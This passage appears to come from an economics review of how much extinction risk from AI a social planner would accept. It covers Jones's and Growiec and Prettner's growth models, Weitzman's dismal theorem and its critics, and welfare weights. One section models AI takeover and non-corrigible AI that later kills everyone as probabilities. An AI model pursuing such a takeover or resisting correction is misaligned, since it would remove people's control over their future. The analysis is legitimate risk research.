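Suppose that a safe AI would make consumption infinite at once. With η at 2, utility would rise from 6 to its upper limit of 7. If consumption would otherwise stay constant, the planner would accept a 1 in 7 chance of extinction. But at Jones's discount rate, ordinary growth would deliver half of that gain anyway, so the cutoff is 1 in 14, or 7.1%. If AI instead raised growth to 10% a year, the cutoff would be 4.9%, so going from very fast growth to infinite consumption adds little to the risk the planner would accept. With η at 1 or below, the planner would accept any risk short of certain extinction for infinite consumption. Jones finds this unappealing and notes that much of the economic literature uses values above 1.

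New products may raise the ceiling, ū. In *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, an online summary and extension of the model, Houlden relays the economist Trammell's point that someone with unlimited wealth today can live better than someone with unlimited wealth a thousand years ago, because medicines and electronics now exist. If AI raised the ceiling from 7 to 8, the planner in the static example would accept a risk of 1 in 4 instead of 1 in 7.

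### Longer lives

AI might also cure diseases. Jones considers an AI that cuts the yearly death rate from 1% to 0.5%, which raises life expectancy from 100 years to 200. The table gives the highest acceptable one-off risk of extinction, in per cent.

| η | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the deaths | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and half the deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0 | 57.2 | 93.4 | 95.1 |
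| 2 | 4.9 | 29.0 | 7.1 | 30.4 |
| 3 | 1.9 | 26.5 | 2.6 | 26.9 |

Longer life has such a large effect because the ceiling doesn't limit it. Extra consumption makes each year slightly better, whereas a lower death rate adds years and extinction removes them. In the model, a constant stream of wellbeing is worth its yearly amount divided by ρ − b + m, where b is the birth rate and m the death rate. Jones sets ρ − b at 1%, so lowering m from 1% to 0.5% reduces the divisor from 2% to 1.5% and makes the future a third more valuable. A planner who saw no value in extra consumption would therefore still accept an extinction risk of up to 1 − 1.5/2, or 25%. Houlden explains with this calculation why the cutoffs for high η are close to 25%.

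Doubling the human lifespan is a lot to assume, but smaller gains matter too. If AI cut the death rate only from 1% to 0.9%, life expectancy would rise by 11 years. By the same formula, this gain alone would justify a 5% risk of extinction. At η = 2, permanent growth of 10% a year justifies no more risk than this.

If AI brings only wealth, a planner who cares more about the distant future accepts less risk, because extinction would destroy more. With infinite consumption and η at 2, lowering ρ − b to −0.45% cuts the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1%. If AI also halves the death rate, the same change raises the acceptable risk from 30% to 91%. The divisor is then 0.55% without AI and 0.05% with it, so the future with AI counts about eleven times as much. Part of this effect comes from population growth, because Jones holds the birth rate fixed, so fewer deaths mean more people forever. His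 simpler example avoids this by fixing the number of people born each year. In that example, if the planner does not discount, doubling the length of each life justifies a risk of up to 50%.

Here too, Jones treats extinction as a sum of individual deaths. If a one in ten chance that everyone dies counted as worse than the certain death of a tenth of the population, every cutoff would be lower. The model compares AI now with no AI ever. If the same cures could come later at less risk, the planner would also have to compare launch dates, as in Bostrom's model.

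### Growth without AI, and a pause

In Jones's first model, consumption grows only while the AI is running. Houlden adds ordinary growth of 2% a year after the AI is switched off, and spreads the risk over the years of use. With η just above 1, AI growth of 10% and a yearly risk of 1%, the best period of use falls from 37 years to 15, and the total risk of extinction falls from about 31% to 14%.

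With log utility, the new stopping rule is

v(c) + g₀/ρ = (g − g₀)/δ,

where g₀ is growth without AI. The right-hand side is 8 instead of 10, because AI now adds only 8 points of growth. The left-hand side is larger because extinction would also destroy the benefits of ordinary growth. At a discount rate of 4%, the rule becomes 6 + log c + 0.5 = 8. The planner stops when log c reaches 1.5, after 15 years. With η at 2, the planner never starts the AI at any discount rate below 7%. Ordinary growth makes much less difference if AI raises growth to 30%.

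Houlden then lets the planner delay the launch to work on safety. Waiting postpones the growth, and discounting makes later growth worth less. He assumes that a six-month pause would lower the yearly risk from 1% to 0.95% or 0.9%, and that the AI would bring 30% growth. The pause raised welfare only when η was low and either the discount rate was low or the pause cut the risk to 0.9%. The largest gain was 3.27% of the value of the future, and the losses were around 0.4%.

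If safety work lowers the yearly risk by about 10% for each year of waiting, longer pauses can be worthwhile. Houlden's examples include a 5-year pause, which lowers the yearly risk to 0.6%, and a 13-year pause, which lowers it to 0.27%. His original results showed no benefit from pausing in many other cases, but in August 2025 he reported an error in the code. The corrected results include worthwhile pauses that the original results missed.

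Safety work that lowers the yearly risk can raise the total risk the planner accepts, because a safer AI is worth running for longer. In Jones's first model with log utility, halving the yearly risk to 0.5% extends the run from 40 years to 140 and raises the total risk from 33% to 50%. With η at 2, the same halving extends the run from 4.5 years to 11 and raises the total risk from 4.4% to 5.3%.

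### Extinction at once or decades later

Jones's second model has a single moment of danger. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, also consider AI that seems safe at first. They study transformative AI, meaning AI that does every economically valuable task better than people. "Doom" is human extinction or permanent disempowerment, and its probability is

p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄.

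Here p₁ is the chance that transformative AI arrives, p₂ the chance that it then takes over the important decisions, and p₃ the chance that its goals conflict with human flourishing from the start. If they don't, p₄ is the chance that the AI is not corrigible, meaning that nobody can correct its goals when they later turn out to be wrong. Setting all four to one half gives a p(doom) of 19%.

Two people can agree on p(doom) and still face quite different odds of a good takeover. If the four probabilities (that transformative AI arrives, that it takes over, and that each of two kinds of failure occurs) are all one half, the chance of a takeover that goes well is only 6%. In another illustration, transformative AI is certain to arrive, has an 80% chance of taking over, and has a 10% chance of each kind of failure. The probability of doom is then 15%, and the probability of a good takeover is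 65%.

Things can go wrong in several ways after a takeover. The AI may care about something other than people. It may pursue human consumption but define it in a way that leaves out a necessity, such as fresh water, or includes something lethal, such as a new addictive drug. Growth may have side effects that build up unnoticed, or the AI may stop working after people have come to depend on it.

Growiec and Prettner assume that growth can't accelerate sharply without a takeover, because slow human decisions would hold back an otherwise automated economy. They set growth at 1.75% a year without a takeover and between 5% and 40% with one. If people could keep control and still get 10% growth, much of the reason for accepting a takeover would disappear.

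They set η to 0.7, 1, 1.5 and 2, and regard values above 1 as realistic. They keep the lower values partly because the political leaders or company heads who make the decision may be unusually willing to gamble. The table shows what their planner would accept with a 3% discount rate and 30% growth after a takeover. In the last column, the yearly risk rises with consumption towards a limit, and the figure is the highest limit the planner would accept.

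| η | Earliest acceptable date for certain extinction, years after takeover | Highest acceptable chance of immediate extinction | Highest acceptable long-run yearly risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 20 | anything short of certainty | 8.9% |
| 1 | 42 | 45% | 1.7% |
| 1.5 | 196 | 0.28% | 0.009% |
| 2 | 379 | 0.001% | 0.00004% |

With η at the baseline of 1.5, the planner would also accept a 1.2% chance that the AI proves non-corrigible and kills everyone after 50 years, if the immediate risk is only 0.003%. If the yearly risk rises without limit with the logarithm of consumption, the planner never builds the AI. With log utility, society would give up 87.5% of its consumption every year to remove a 10% chance of immediate extinction.

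In the first row, with η at 0.7, the planner would accept everyone's certain death in just over 20 years in return for growth that makes people about 440 times richer by then. This seems a better reason to doubt that utility rises so steeply with consumption than to accept the trade.

Growiec and Prettner conclude that more patient planners accept a higher immediate risk of extinction because they place more value on the growth that follows. Their results support this for log utility, where the acceptable risk rises from 34% at a discount rate of 5% to 88% at 0.2%. At η = 1.5, the same change in the discount rate lowers the acceptable risk from 0.28% to 0.08%, because the ceiling on utility limits what growth can add and a patient planner loses more if humanity goes extinct.

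They also warn that η is used for two purposes. Economists mostly estimate it from how people spread their consumption over time or respond to ordinary financial risks, and nobody knows whether the same number describes how humanity should treat a risk to its existence.

### Where life is worth nothing

Jones finds that a planner with η = 2 is cautious, and so do Growiec and Prettner, but the risks their planners would accept differ widely. Jones's planner would accept a 4.9% risk of extinction for 10% growth, while Growiec and Prettner's would accept only a 0.001% risk for 30% growth. Most of the gap comes from where each model sets utility to zero.

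The zero point of the wellbeing scale doesn't matter for most decisions. Suppose wellbeing is 2 without AI and 4 with it. Adding 10 to both numbers leaves the gain at 2, so a planner choosing between two safe policies would make the same choice. But extinction has a fixed value of zero. With the original numbers, the planner would accept up to a 50% chance of extinction to move from 2 to 4. After adding 10, the planner would accept only up to about a 14% chance to move from 12 to 14.

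Growiec and Prettner therefore treat it as essential to fix the level of consumption at which life is worth nothing. They use

u(C) = (C^(1−η) − 1)/(1−η),

where C is consumption divided by the minimum needed to survive. Utility is zero when C is 1, and the model excludes anything lower. Their results imply that C today is about 47,000. That looks like yearly American consumption in dollars, in which case life becomes worthless at $1 a year. A year of life is then worth about 430 years' consumption when η is 1.5, or some $20 million. Jones's figure, which rests on the usual VSL, is $250,000. With η at 2, a year of life is worth 47,000 years' consumption.

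The next table shows the highest acceptable chance of immediate extinction. It keeps their discount rate and growth rates and changes only the zero. The first column of results is theirs. The second sets the zero at $1 a day, the subsistence level that Ferranna and colleagues use. The third sets it so that a year of life is worth six years of consumption, as in Jones's model.

| η | Zero at $1 a year | Zero at $1 a day | Year of life worth six years' consumption |
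|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 63% | 59% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% | 5.4% | 16% |
| 2 | 0.001% | 0.42% | 7.8% |

At η = 1.5, raising the consumption level at which utility is zero from $1 a year to $1 a day makes the acceptable risk almost 20 times higher. The medians in the last two AI Impacts surveys, 5% and 10%, fall within the range in that row. So two planners who agree on η, growth and the risk of extinction could still disagree about whether to build the AI because they set zero utility at different consumption levels.

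In Jones's model with η at 2, matching the VSL puts zero utility at a seventh of average American consumption, or about $5,700 a year. Much of the world's population lives on less, so the model implies that their lives are worse than death. With log utility, the zero point is about $100 a year, which is easier to believe, but utility has no upper limit. A curve that is nearly logarithmic at low incomes and flattens at high ones might avoid both problems, but its upper limit would still be a guess, since nobody has lived at the levels of consumption in question.

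The same difficulty comes up when the model values the number of people. In *Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model*, harsimony (2024) assumes that AI delivers infinite consumption and doubles population growth from 1% to 2% a year. The acceptable risk is 52% if every additional person counts equally, 36% if value rises with the logarithm of population, and 8% if it flattens out even faster. harsimony gets the 36% by setting the starting population to 1, arguing that shifting a utility function changes nothing. But the logarithm of 1 is zero, so the people alive today contribute no value at the start, and the result depends entirely on how fast the population grows.

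## Very small probabilities and the climate catastrophe debate

When η is above 1, utility in Jones's growth models has an upper limit but falls without limit as consumption approaches zero. Jones avoids unlimited losses by giving extinction a fixed utility of zero. Climate economists usually describe a disaster as a fall in consumption, which doesn't limit the loss in this way. *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (Weitzman 2009) showed that cost-benefit analysis can then break down, because the expected damage from an unlikely disaster may be infinite. Weitzman called this result the dismal theorem.

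### How small chances add up to an infinite loss

If η is 2 and today's consumption is 1, utility is −1/c. A fall in consumption to a tenth then costs 9 units of utility, and a fall to a hundredth costs 99. The table assumes a 1% chance of falling to a tenth. Its last three columns show each loss multiplied by its probability, under three assumptions about how much rarer each further tenfold fall is.

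| Consumption left | Loss of utility | Each step 100 times rarer | Each step 10 times rarer | Each step 5 times rarer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/10 | 9 | 0.090 | 0.090 | 0.090 |
| 1/100 | 99 | 0.010 | 0.099 | 0.198 |
| 1/1,000 | 999 | 0.001 | 0.100 | 0.400 |
| 1/10,000 | 9,999 | 0.0001 | 0.100 | 0.800 |
| Sum if the steps never end | | 0.101 | no limit | no limit |

Suppose each step up in severity causes 10 times as much harm as the last, and the first step has a 1 in 100 chance. If each step is 100 times rarer than the last, the worst disasters add little to the expected harm, and an analyst can safely leave them out. If each step is 10 times rarer, every step adds about the same amount, so the total keeps growing as steps are added. If each step is only 5 times rarer, each adds twice as much as the one before. The tenth step then has a chance of about 1 in 200 million, but it contributes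 more than the first nine combined.

Statisticians call a distribution thin-tailed if the probabilities of events shrink at least exponentially as the events become more extreme, and fat-tailed if they shrink more slowly. The normal distribution, or bell curve, has thin tails. In it, an event more than three standard deviations above the mean occurs only 0.13% of the time (Conte and Kelly, 2021).

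Weitzman argues that uncertainty about a distribution's spread turns thin tails into fat ones. Suppose the logarithm of consumption two centuries from now follows a normal distribution. If economists knew its spread, the expected damage would be finite. But they have to estimate the spread from a limited number of observations. Averaging over all the possible spreads gives a different distribution, Student's t, which looks almost the same in the middle but has fat tails. The chance that log consumption falls by some amount y then shrinks only as a power of y, while the value of an extra dollar grows exponentially, as e^(ηy). The exponential growth outweighs the shrinking probability, so the expected damage is infinite. More data make the tail thinner, but the expected damage remains infinite for any finite amount of data.

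Strictly, the theorem concerns how much consumption people would give up today for one certain extra unit in the future. That amount is infinite for any η above zero. The expected loss of utility, used in the table, is infinite only if η exceeds 1.

Weitzman's climate figures come from 22 studies of how much the planet would warm if carbon dioxide doubled. After adding a rough allowance for gases released by thawing soils, he put the chance of eventual warming above 10°C at 5%, and above 20°C at 1%. He calls these estimates unbelievably crude, but thinks their crudeness strengthens his argument, because poorly known probabilities make the tail fat.

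### Nordhaus and Pindyck reply

Taken literally, the theorem implies that society should give up nearly all its income to reduce warming slightly. Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, replies that this result follows only if the tails are fat enough relative to η.

Suppose the chance that consumption falls below a fraction c of today's level is proportional to c^k. A low k means a fat tail. The expected loss of utility is finite if k exceeds η − 1, which is 1 in the table above. In that table, k is 2 where each step is 100 times rarer than the last, 1 where it is 10 times rarer, and 0.7 where it is 5 times rarer.

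To estimate k, Nordhaus looked at changes in output per head over ten-year periods in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. Output fell by at least 15% in about 11% of cases and by more than half in 1.1%. He estimated k at 4.2 for all these disasters and 2.4 for falls of more than 70%. Taking k to be about 3, he concluded that η would have to be at least 4 for the theorem to apply, which is higher than economists normally observe.

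That threshold is right for the expected loss of utility. Weitzman's theorem is about the value of an extra dollar, which becomes infinite at a lower η, once η reaches k. With Nordhaus's estimates this happens at an η of about 3, or 2.4 for the worst collapses, and some economists use values that high. National collapses are also an imperfect guide to a global one, since a ruined country can still trade with its neighbours and receive aid. The most extreme observations in Nordhaus's data all come from Liberia.

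Nordhaus's stronger objection is that the theorem contains no policy. A cost-benefit analysis compares outcomes with and without a measure. If no measure could stop the very worst asteroids, they have no bearing on how much to spend on asteroid defence, however terrible they would be. The same applies to spending on AI safety.

He also argues that ice-core records rule out warming of more than about 12°C for each doubling of carbon dioxide. Weitzman's paper counters this kind of argument by saying that a limit on temperature does not limit the damage, because nobody knows how bad life would be at such temperatures. In *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique*, a 2009 response to an earlier version of the objections, Weitzman adds that Nordhaus's climate model uses the same kind of utility function, with η at 2. Nordhaus's results therefore also depend on a function that may give absurd answers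 in extreme cases.

Pindyck (2010), in *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy*, accepts that the tails may be fat and changes the utility function instead. Zero consumption usually means death, which is very bad but not infinitely bad, so he caps the value of an extra dollar.

Pindyck's example compares two distributions for warming by the end of the century that both give about a 10% chance of at least 4.5°C. The chance of at least 20°C is 0.0045% under the thin-tailed distribution and 1.7% under the fat-tailed one. Warming of T degrees leaves a fraction 1/(1 + T) of today's consumption, so 10°C destroys 91% of it, compared with 19% in Nordhaus's model. With η at 2 and no cap, an extra dollar is worth on average 13 times what it is worth today under the thin-tailed distribution, and infinitely more under the fat-tailed one. The table applies a cap to both distributions at different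 levels of consumption.

| Consumption at which the cap applies | Average value of an extra dollar, thin tail | Average value of an extra dollar, fat tail |
|---|---|---|
| 1/9 of today's | 12.2 | 11.0 |
| 1/11 | 12.6 | 12.8 |
| 1/21 | 13.0 | 20.8 |
| 1/101 | 13.0 | 63 |
| 1/1,001 | 13.0 | 298 |

Pindyck points out that if the cap applies early enough, the fat-tailed distribution is less worrying than the thin-tailed one, because the thin-tailed one gives moderately bad outcomes a higher probability. But under the fat-tailed distribution, the answer depends heavily on where the cap is. Weitzman had expected this. He says anyone can remove the infinity, but the result is still a large number that depends on a limit nobody understands well.

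### A price for human survival

Weitzman sets his own cap by putting a value on survival. He assumes that people die if consumption falls to a level D, and gives death a utility of zero:

u(c) = (c^(1−η) − D^(1−η)) / (1 − η).

This is the form that Ferranna and colleagues use, with D in place of their subsistence income. If L is the value of survival in multiples of today's consumption, then

D = [1 + (η − 1)L]^(−1/(η−1)).

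With η at 2, this is 1/(1 + L). An ordinary VSL is roughly 100 times yearly consumption, which puts D at about 1% of today's consumption. Weitzman thinks the survival of civilisation should count for much more, so he tries an L of 1,000, which puts D at about 0.1%. These are the caps in the last two rows of the table above.

He then asks what people would pay to remove a 0.5% chance of a catastrophe that ends all life. With L at 1,000 and η at 2, utility today is 1,001 − 1, or 1,000, and the risk lowers its expected value to 995. People would pay until 1,001 − 1/c equals 995, where c is consumption relative to today's level. That makes c one sixth, so they would give up 83% of their consumption. With L at 100, they would give up 33%.

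The cap assumes that a society would trade consumption for a better chance of surviving at some rate, but nobody has measured that rate. Weitzman claims only that his method is better than the alternatives, not that it is natural. As in the growth models, the value of survival also determines the level of consumption at which life stops being worth living, and an L of 1,000 puts that level at about $56 a year for the average American. Someone might value civilisation very highly for its culture or its future generations without believing that life is worth living on so little. The cap also rules out fates worse than extinction, because it allows nothing to be worse than zero.

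Jones, like Shulman and Thornley, also puts a finite price on death, so their calculations never give an infinite loss from AI and the dismal theorem doesn't overturn them. But the theorem does suggest that their results depend on a price for everyone's survival that is much less certain than the VSL they use.

### Several catastrophes at once

Weitzman lists other possible catastrophes that might be as bad as climate change, including pandemics, asteroids, nuclear proliferation and "runaway computer systems". He was more worried about climate change than about any of them, partly because evidence about past collisions limits the probability of a large asteroid impact. AI has no comparable record, so on that criterion it looks more like climate change than asteroids.

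He concedes that each of these risks may need its own cost-benefit analysis. Martin and Pindyck (2015), in *Averting Catastrophes*, show that separate analyses can give the wrong answer. In their simplest example, two catastrophes will certainly happen at a future date unless society prevents them, and each would halve consumption. Preventing either one costs 35% of consumption, both now and at the future date. With η at 2 and no discounting, the choices compare as follows.

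| Choice | Consumption now | Consumption later | Total utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevent neither | 1 | 0.25 | −5.00 |
| Prevent one | 0.65 | 0.325 | −4.62 |
| Prevent both | 0.4225 | 0.4225 | −4.73 |

Preventing one catastrophe while the other remains a threat is worth 40% of consumption and costs 35%, so each project passes a cost-benefit test by itself. But paying for one project leaves people poorer, and preventing the other catastrophe is then worth only 33% of what they have left. The best choice is therefore to prevent one catastrophe and accept the other.

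In general, an analyst has to compare every possible combination of projects, because choosing the most valuable one first and then considering the rest can lead to the wrong plan. In another of their examples, preventing one catastrophe is worth 50% of consumption and costs 33%, while preventing each of two others is worth 37.5% and costs 20%. If society could prevent only one, it should choose the first. Preventing all three would be better than preventing only the first, but the best plan is to prevent just the two cheaper ones.

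Small projects can cause the same problem if there are enough of them. Suppose there are many independent catastrophes, and preventing each one is worth 2% of consumption and costs 1.5%. Society should prevent 17 of them if η is 2, but only 9 if η is 3. The problem disappears when η is 1, because each project can then be evaluated separately.

Martin and Pindyck apply their rule to seven catastrophes, none of which involves AI, using numbers they stress are rough. With η at 2, society should prevent all of them except earthquakes and a climate catastrophe. With η at 4, it should prevent the climate catastrophe but not bioterrorism, storms or earthquakes.

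For AI, how much this matters depends on the size of the budget. Jones's baseline would take 15.8% of GDP. Spending that much would make the loss of another dollar about 41% more painful for people with an η of 2, so a government could not simply add an equally large programme against pandemics or nuclear war. Shulman and Thornley's package costs about 0.13% of American GDP a year, which is small enough to make the interaction negligible.

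Extinction also changes how the risks affect each other. In Martin and Pindyck's model, people survive a catastrophe but are poorer, so when η is above 1 the threat of a second catastrophe makes it more valuable to prevent the first. If both would kill everyone, the second threat makes preventing the first less valuable. Suppose AI and nuclear war each have an independent 10% chance of causing extinction. Removing the AI risk raises the chance of survival from 81% to 90%, a gain of 9 points instead of the 10 it would be if AI were the only risk, because nuclear war might still kill the people saved from AI. Martin and Pindyck's method of counting deaths also can't be applied to extinction. They treat the death of some share of the population as a loss of at least five times that share of consumption, so the death of a fifth of humanity would already count as the loss of all consumption.

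Some measures reduce several risks at once. Martin and Pindyck suggest treating nuclear and biological terrorism as a single catastrophe if the same policy would prevent both. If AI makes it easier to build a biological weapon, faster vaccine production reduces both pandemic risk and part of the AI risk, and budgeting for each risk separately would undercount its benefits.

### Whether to ignore tiny probabilities

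Nordhaus imagines that the world could spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid that has a tiny chance of hitting the Earth. If zero consumption is infinitely bad, the world should pay whether the chance is 1 in 10 billion or 1 in 10^1,000,000. Philosophers use the word fanaticism for conclusions like this, in which a tiny chance of a bad enough outcome outweighs any certain loss.

An obvious remedy is to treat every probability below some cutoff as zero. People already do something like this, as in Nordhaus's example of a building code that covers only earthquakes with a yearly chance of at least 1%. A cutoff also protects decision-makers from invented threats. Anyone can describe a new way for the world to end, and no evidence could reduce its probability to exactly zero, so without a cutoff, a large enough imagined loss would always outweigh everything else. An estimate of 1 in 10 billion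 also means little if there is a much greater chance that the reasoning behind it is mistaken.

Weitzman considers such cutoffs arbitrary, and objects to treating a probability as exactly zero just because it is small and imprecise. It is hard to say where the line should be. Quiggin (2018), in *Why extremely unlikely climate events matter*, notes that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change calls anything with a probability of up to 5% "extremely unlikely". Most of the dangers people insure against, such as car crashes, would fall into that category.

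A cutoff can also be gamed. Suppose a government ignores risks below 1 in 10,000, and a company's AI system has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe. The company could split this risk into twenty scenarios, each with a chance of 1 in 20,000, and the government would ignore them all. It could also divide the risk by time, since a 1% yearly risk is less than 1 in 36,000 on any given day.

The government could respond by applying the cutoff to the total risk. It would then have to decide which causes to combine and over how many years, and those decisions could determine the result. Even a fair way of totaling the risks would not solve the problem for ordinary safety measures. In the example that introduced the VSL, a measure lowers the risk for each of 100,000 people by 1 in 100,000. A cutoff of 1 in 10,000, applied to each person, would assign the measure no value, although it saves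 one life on average.

Expected value avoids these problems by counting each outcome in proportion to its probability. Twenty risks of 1 in 20,000 count the same as one risk of 1 in 1,000, so splitting a large risk into smaller ones gains nothing. Its defenders add that a government that follows expected value across its many decisions about small risks will save the most lives over the long run. This argument is weaker for extinction, which can happen only once and leaves no long run in which good and bad luck could balance out.

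Maximizing expected value leads to fanaticism only if losses have no limit. At $10 million each, the lives of 340 million Americans are worth $3,400 trillion. Removing a 1 in 10 billion chance of losing them all is therefore worth $340,000 to the United States, and spending $10 trillion to remove the risk makes sense only if its probability is at least about 1 in 340. Expected value therefore rejects the asteroid project without a probability cutoff. (Jones's model also sometimes recommends spending nothing on a small risk, but because the first dollar reduces the risk too little.) Fanaticism is a problem again if we count all the future generations that extinction would prevent, which is one reason Shulman and Thornley leave them out.

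Most published estimates of the risk from AI are well above any cutoff people would find reasonable for ignoring small probabilities, but the effect of a single safety measure may fall below such a cutoff. Shulman and Thornley's proposed $10 billion in AI safety spending would pay for itself if it lowered the risk by only 1 in 65,000, but a government that ignored changes that small would never fund it on those grounds.

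### When nobody agrees on the probability

Some decision rules don't use probabilities. The best known, maximin, chooses the policy whose worst outcome is least bad. Zito Guerriero, Kapeller and Ankel-Peters (2026) point out in *Normative Aspects in Modeling the Urgency of Climate Policy* that ordinary expected utility turns into maximin as η rises without limit. Only the worst-off person then matters, and because the calculation also covers different possible futures, that is the worst-off person in the worst future, however unlikely that future is. In the same review, they also find that welfare weights have become rare in climate economics.

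Maximin is little help in comparing policies on extinction risk. If AI could kill everyone with or without a safety programme, both policies have the same worst outcome, so maximin ranks them equally. Lashkari's suggestion of planning for the worst believable probability avoids this, because a policy can still make extinction less likely. But people must then agree on which probabilities are believable.

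Another approach is to repeat the analysis over a range of probabilities and see whether the decision changes. For example, a measure might cost the United States $1 trillion and remove a tenth of the risk of extinction. At a VSL of $10 million, it would be worth $0.34 trillion if the risk is 0.1%, $3.4 trillion if it is 1%, and $34 trillion if it is 10%. People who disagree about whether the risk is 1% or 10% can still agree to pay for the measure. Nordhaus proposes a similar check, which includes rarer and rarer disasters to see whether the best policy converges.

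The same figures give a break-even probability, the level at which benefits equal costs. For this measure it is a risk of about 0.3%. If the effect of a measure is uncertain too, the analyst can calculate the smallest change in probability that would justify the cost:

break-even change = cost / (population × VSL).

Spending $100 billion in a year, which Jones called straightforward to justify, breaks even if it lowers the probability of catastrophe by about 1 in 34,000. That is about 0.3% of a 1% risk, or 0.03% of a 10% risk.

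A break-even figure replaces a question nobody can answer precisely with one whose answer may be obvious. It works well for cheap measures with a plausible effect. But someone still has to judge whether the measure achieves the required change, and when the stakes are this high, the required change is so small that almost any proposal can appear to pass. The figure also doesn't show which of two measures is better. In the 2011 version of his paper, *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change*, Nordhaus concludes that there is no universal rule for when to use cost-benefit analysis.

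### Why markets don't supply the missing price

Insurance premiums give at least a rough idea of how likely many ordinary dangers are. The economist Tyler Cowen wants people who predict an AI catastrophe to bet on it in financial markets, so that their claims can be tested against prices. According to Hindustan Times' *You can't trade your way through the AI apocalypse*, such bets are hard to place.

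Markets price some of the milder risks. Fear of AI-assisted hacking has helped raise the value of cybersecurity companies such as CrowdStrike, whose share price more than doubled in six months. Insurers have been more reluctant. Insurance Services Office, which writes standard terms for the industry, has issued a template that excludes damage caused by generative AI from many kinds of claim, and several big insurers have asked regulators to let them exclude such risks. A few start-ups hope to sell this cover, but they are tiny compared with the possible losses. Buyers and sellers lack the evidence they need to agree on a premium.

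The exclusions show that insurers cannot price even limited damage from AI with confidence. They are little evidence of how likely extinction is, because insurance against extinction would fail even if everyone knew the probability. Nobody would be left to pay or receive a claim, so the policy would be worth nothing to the buyer whether the chance was 0.1% or 10%. Betting against the stock market has a similar drawback, because it pays only if prices fall early enough for the investor to spend the winnings, and a catastrophe without warning would leave no time for that. Calm markets are therefore weak evidence that the risk is low.

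## Who gains and who pays when risks are reduced

Extinction would kill rich and poor alike, so a measure that makes it less likely improves everyone's chance of survival by the same amount. The costs of the measure can fall unevenly. Charging everyone the same amount takes a larger share of a poor person's income, while delaying a profitable technology may cost shareholders most. Distributional weights can therefore change the result of a cost-benefit analysis even when everyone faces the same risk.

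### Whose survival counts for more

Adler and colleagues leave costs aside and compare two people who face the same risk of death but differ in wealth. An unweighted cost-benefit analysis that uses each person's own value of a statistical life always puts a higher value on protecting the richer one. So does a utilitarian social welfare function, because the richer person gains more wellbeing by surviving. Prioritarianism gives each unit of that larger gain less weight, so it can favour either person or neither.

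The table shows the size of these effects for a person who consumes $150,000 a year and one who consumes $30,000. The calculations use the wellbeing score of Ferranna and colleagues, with η at 1.3, subsistence at $1 a day, and no value placed on leaving money to others.

| Rule | Value of protecting the richer person, relative to the poorer |
|---|---|
| Unweighted, each person's own VSL | 9.2 |
| Utilitarian | 1.14 |
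| Ex ante prioritarian, α = 1 | 1.00 |
| Ex ante prioritarian, α = 2 | 0.88 |

VSL and utilitarianism both favour the richer person. VSL does so far more strongly because it measures survival in dollars, and a rich person can give up many dollars without losing much wellbeing. A prioritarian who applies g to actual outcomes instead of prospects also favours the richer person if death has a value of zero, because both deaths are then equally bad and a rich survivor is better off than a poor one.

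VSL and ex ante prioritarianism put a higher value on protecting people who are already in danger, while utilitarianism and the simplest ex post form of prioritarianism do not. Under the VSL formula, if people place no value on leaving money behind when they die, a patient with a 50% chance of surviving the year would pay twice as much as a healthy person with the same income for the same increase in the chance of survival.

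### A two-group example

In a hypothetical country, a fifth of the people each consume $150,000 a year and the rest each consume $30,000, so the average is $54,000. Each person's VSL is 180 times their annual consumption, the ratio Jones uses for the average American, which gives $27 million for a rich person and $5.4 million for a poor one. If a policy cuts the risk of extinction by 1 in 10,000, each rich person would pay up to $2,700 for it and each poor person up to $540, an average of $972.

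With η at 1.3, the weights are

(54,000/150,000)^1.3 = 0.265 for the rich, and (54,000/30,000)^1.3 = 2.147 for the poor.

The weighted benefit per head is then 0.2 × 0.265 × $2,700 + 0.8 × 2.147 × $540, or about $1,071.

The protection is worth 1.8% of a year's consumption to each person. If everyone pays the same percentage of their consumption, everyone gains when that percentage is below 1.8% and loses when it is above. The policy therefore breaks even at 1.8% with or without welfare weights. Weights can change the result only when a policy makes some people better off and others worse off.

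If everyone pays the same levy, the policy breaks even at $972 per person without welfare weights. Weighting a dollar at 0.265 for the rich 20% and 2.147 for the poor 80% makes each dollar of the levy count as 0.2 × 0.265 + 0.8 × 2.147, or $1.77 on average, and lowers the break-even levy to about $605. At $800, the policy therefore passes only the unweighted test. Each rich person gains $1,900 on net, while each poor person loses $260.

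If only the rich pay, the weights have the opposite effect and raise the break-even payment from $4,860 per rich person to about $20,200. That is 13% of a rich person's consumption, so losing it would make their remaining dollars noticeably more valuable to them. Accounting for this lowers the break-even payment to about $18,600.

Defenders of unweighted sums reply that governments can redistribute income more efficiently through taxes and benefits than through regulation, so regulators should focus on maximizing the total. Bressler and Heal (2022) set out this argument and the objections to it in *Valuing Excess Deaths Caused by Climate Change*. With the $800 levy, each rich person could fully compensate four poor ones for $1,040 and still be $860 better off. If the government arranges that transfer, everybody gains and the analyst needs no weights, but otherwise four-fifths of the population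 are worse off. Bressler and Heal quote a proposal by Kenneth Arrow and other economists that analysts should ask whether compensation is likely, instead of whether it is possible.

Analysts often lack the information to apply welfare weights. Ferranna and colleagues note that conventional studies sometimes report who benefits but have rarely considered who pays. They describe an imaginary programme that costs $100 million in a low-income country of 30 million people. With their utilitarian weights, that cost counts as about $136 million if everyone pays the same amount, and about $77 million if people pay in proportion to income.

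The two-group example also contains an inconsistency that can arise in real appraisals. After weighting, a rich person's life counts as $7.2 million and a poor person's as $11.6 million, but Adler and colleagues show that a utilitarian should value the rich person's survival more. The example assumes that the VSL rises in proportion to consumption, while the value of a dollar falls more than proportionally. Together, these assumptions imply that survival adds less to a rich person's wellbeing than to a poor person's, which contradicts the standard model.

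Weights would matter even for proportional costs if the average benefit stayed at $972 but we used the VSLs behind the earlier table, which differ by a factor of nine. Weighting would then lower the break-even cost from 1.8% of consumption to about 1.4%. Bressler and Heal treat η as equal to the rate at which VSL rises with income, which gives every life the same weighted value. A later abstract, *Valuing Deaths Caused by Climate Change*, says more cautiously that weighting values lives "nearly or exactly equally depending on parameter values".

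### One VSL for everybody

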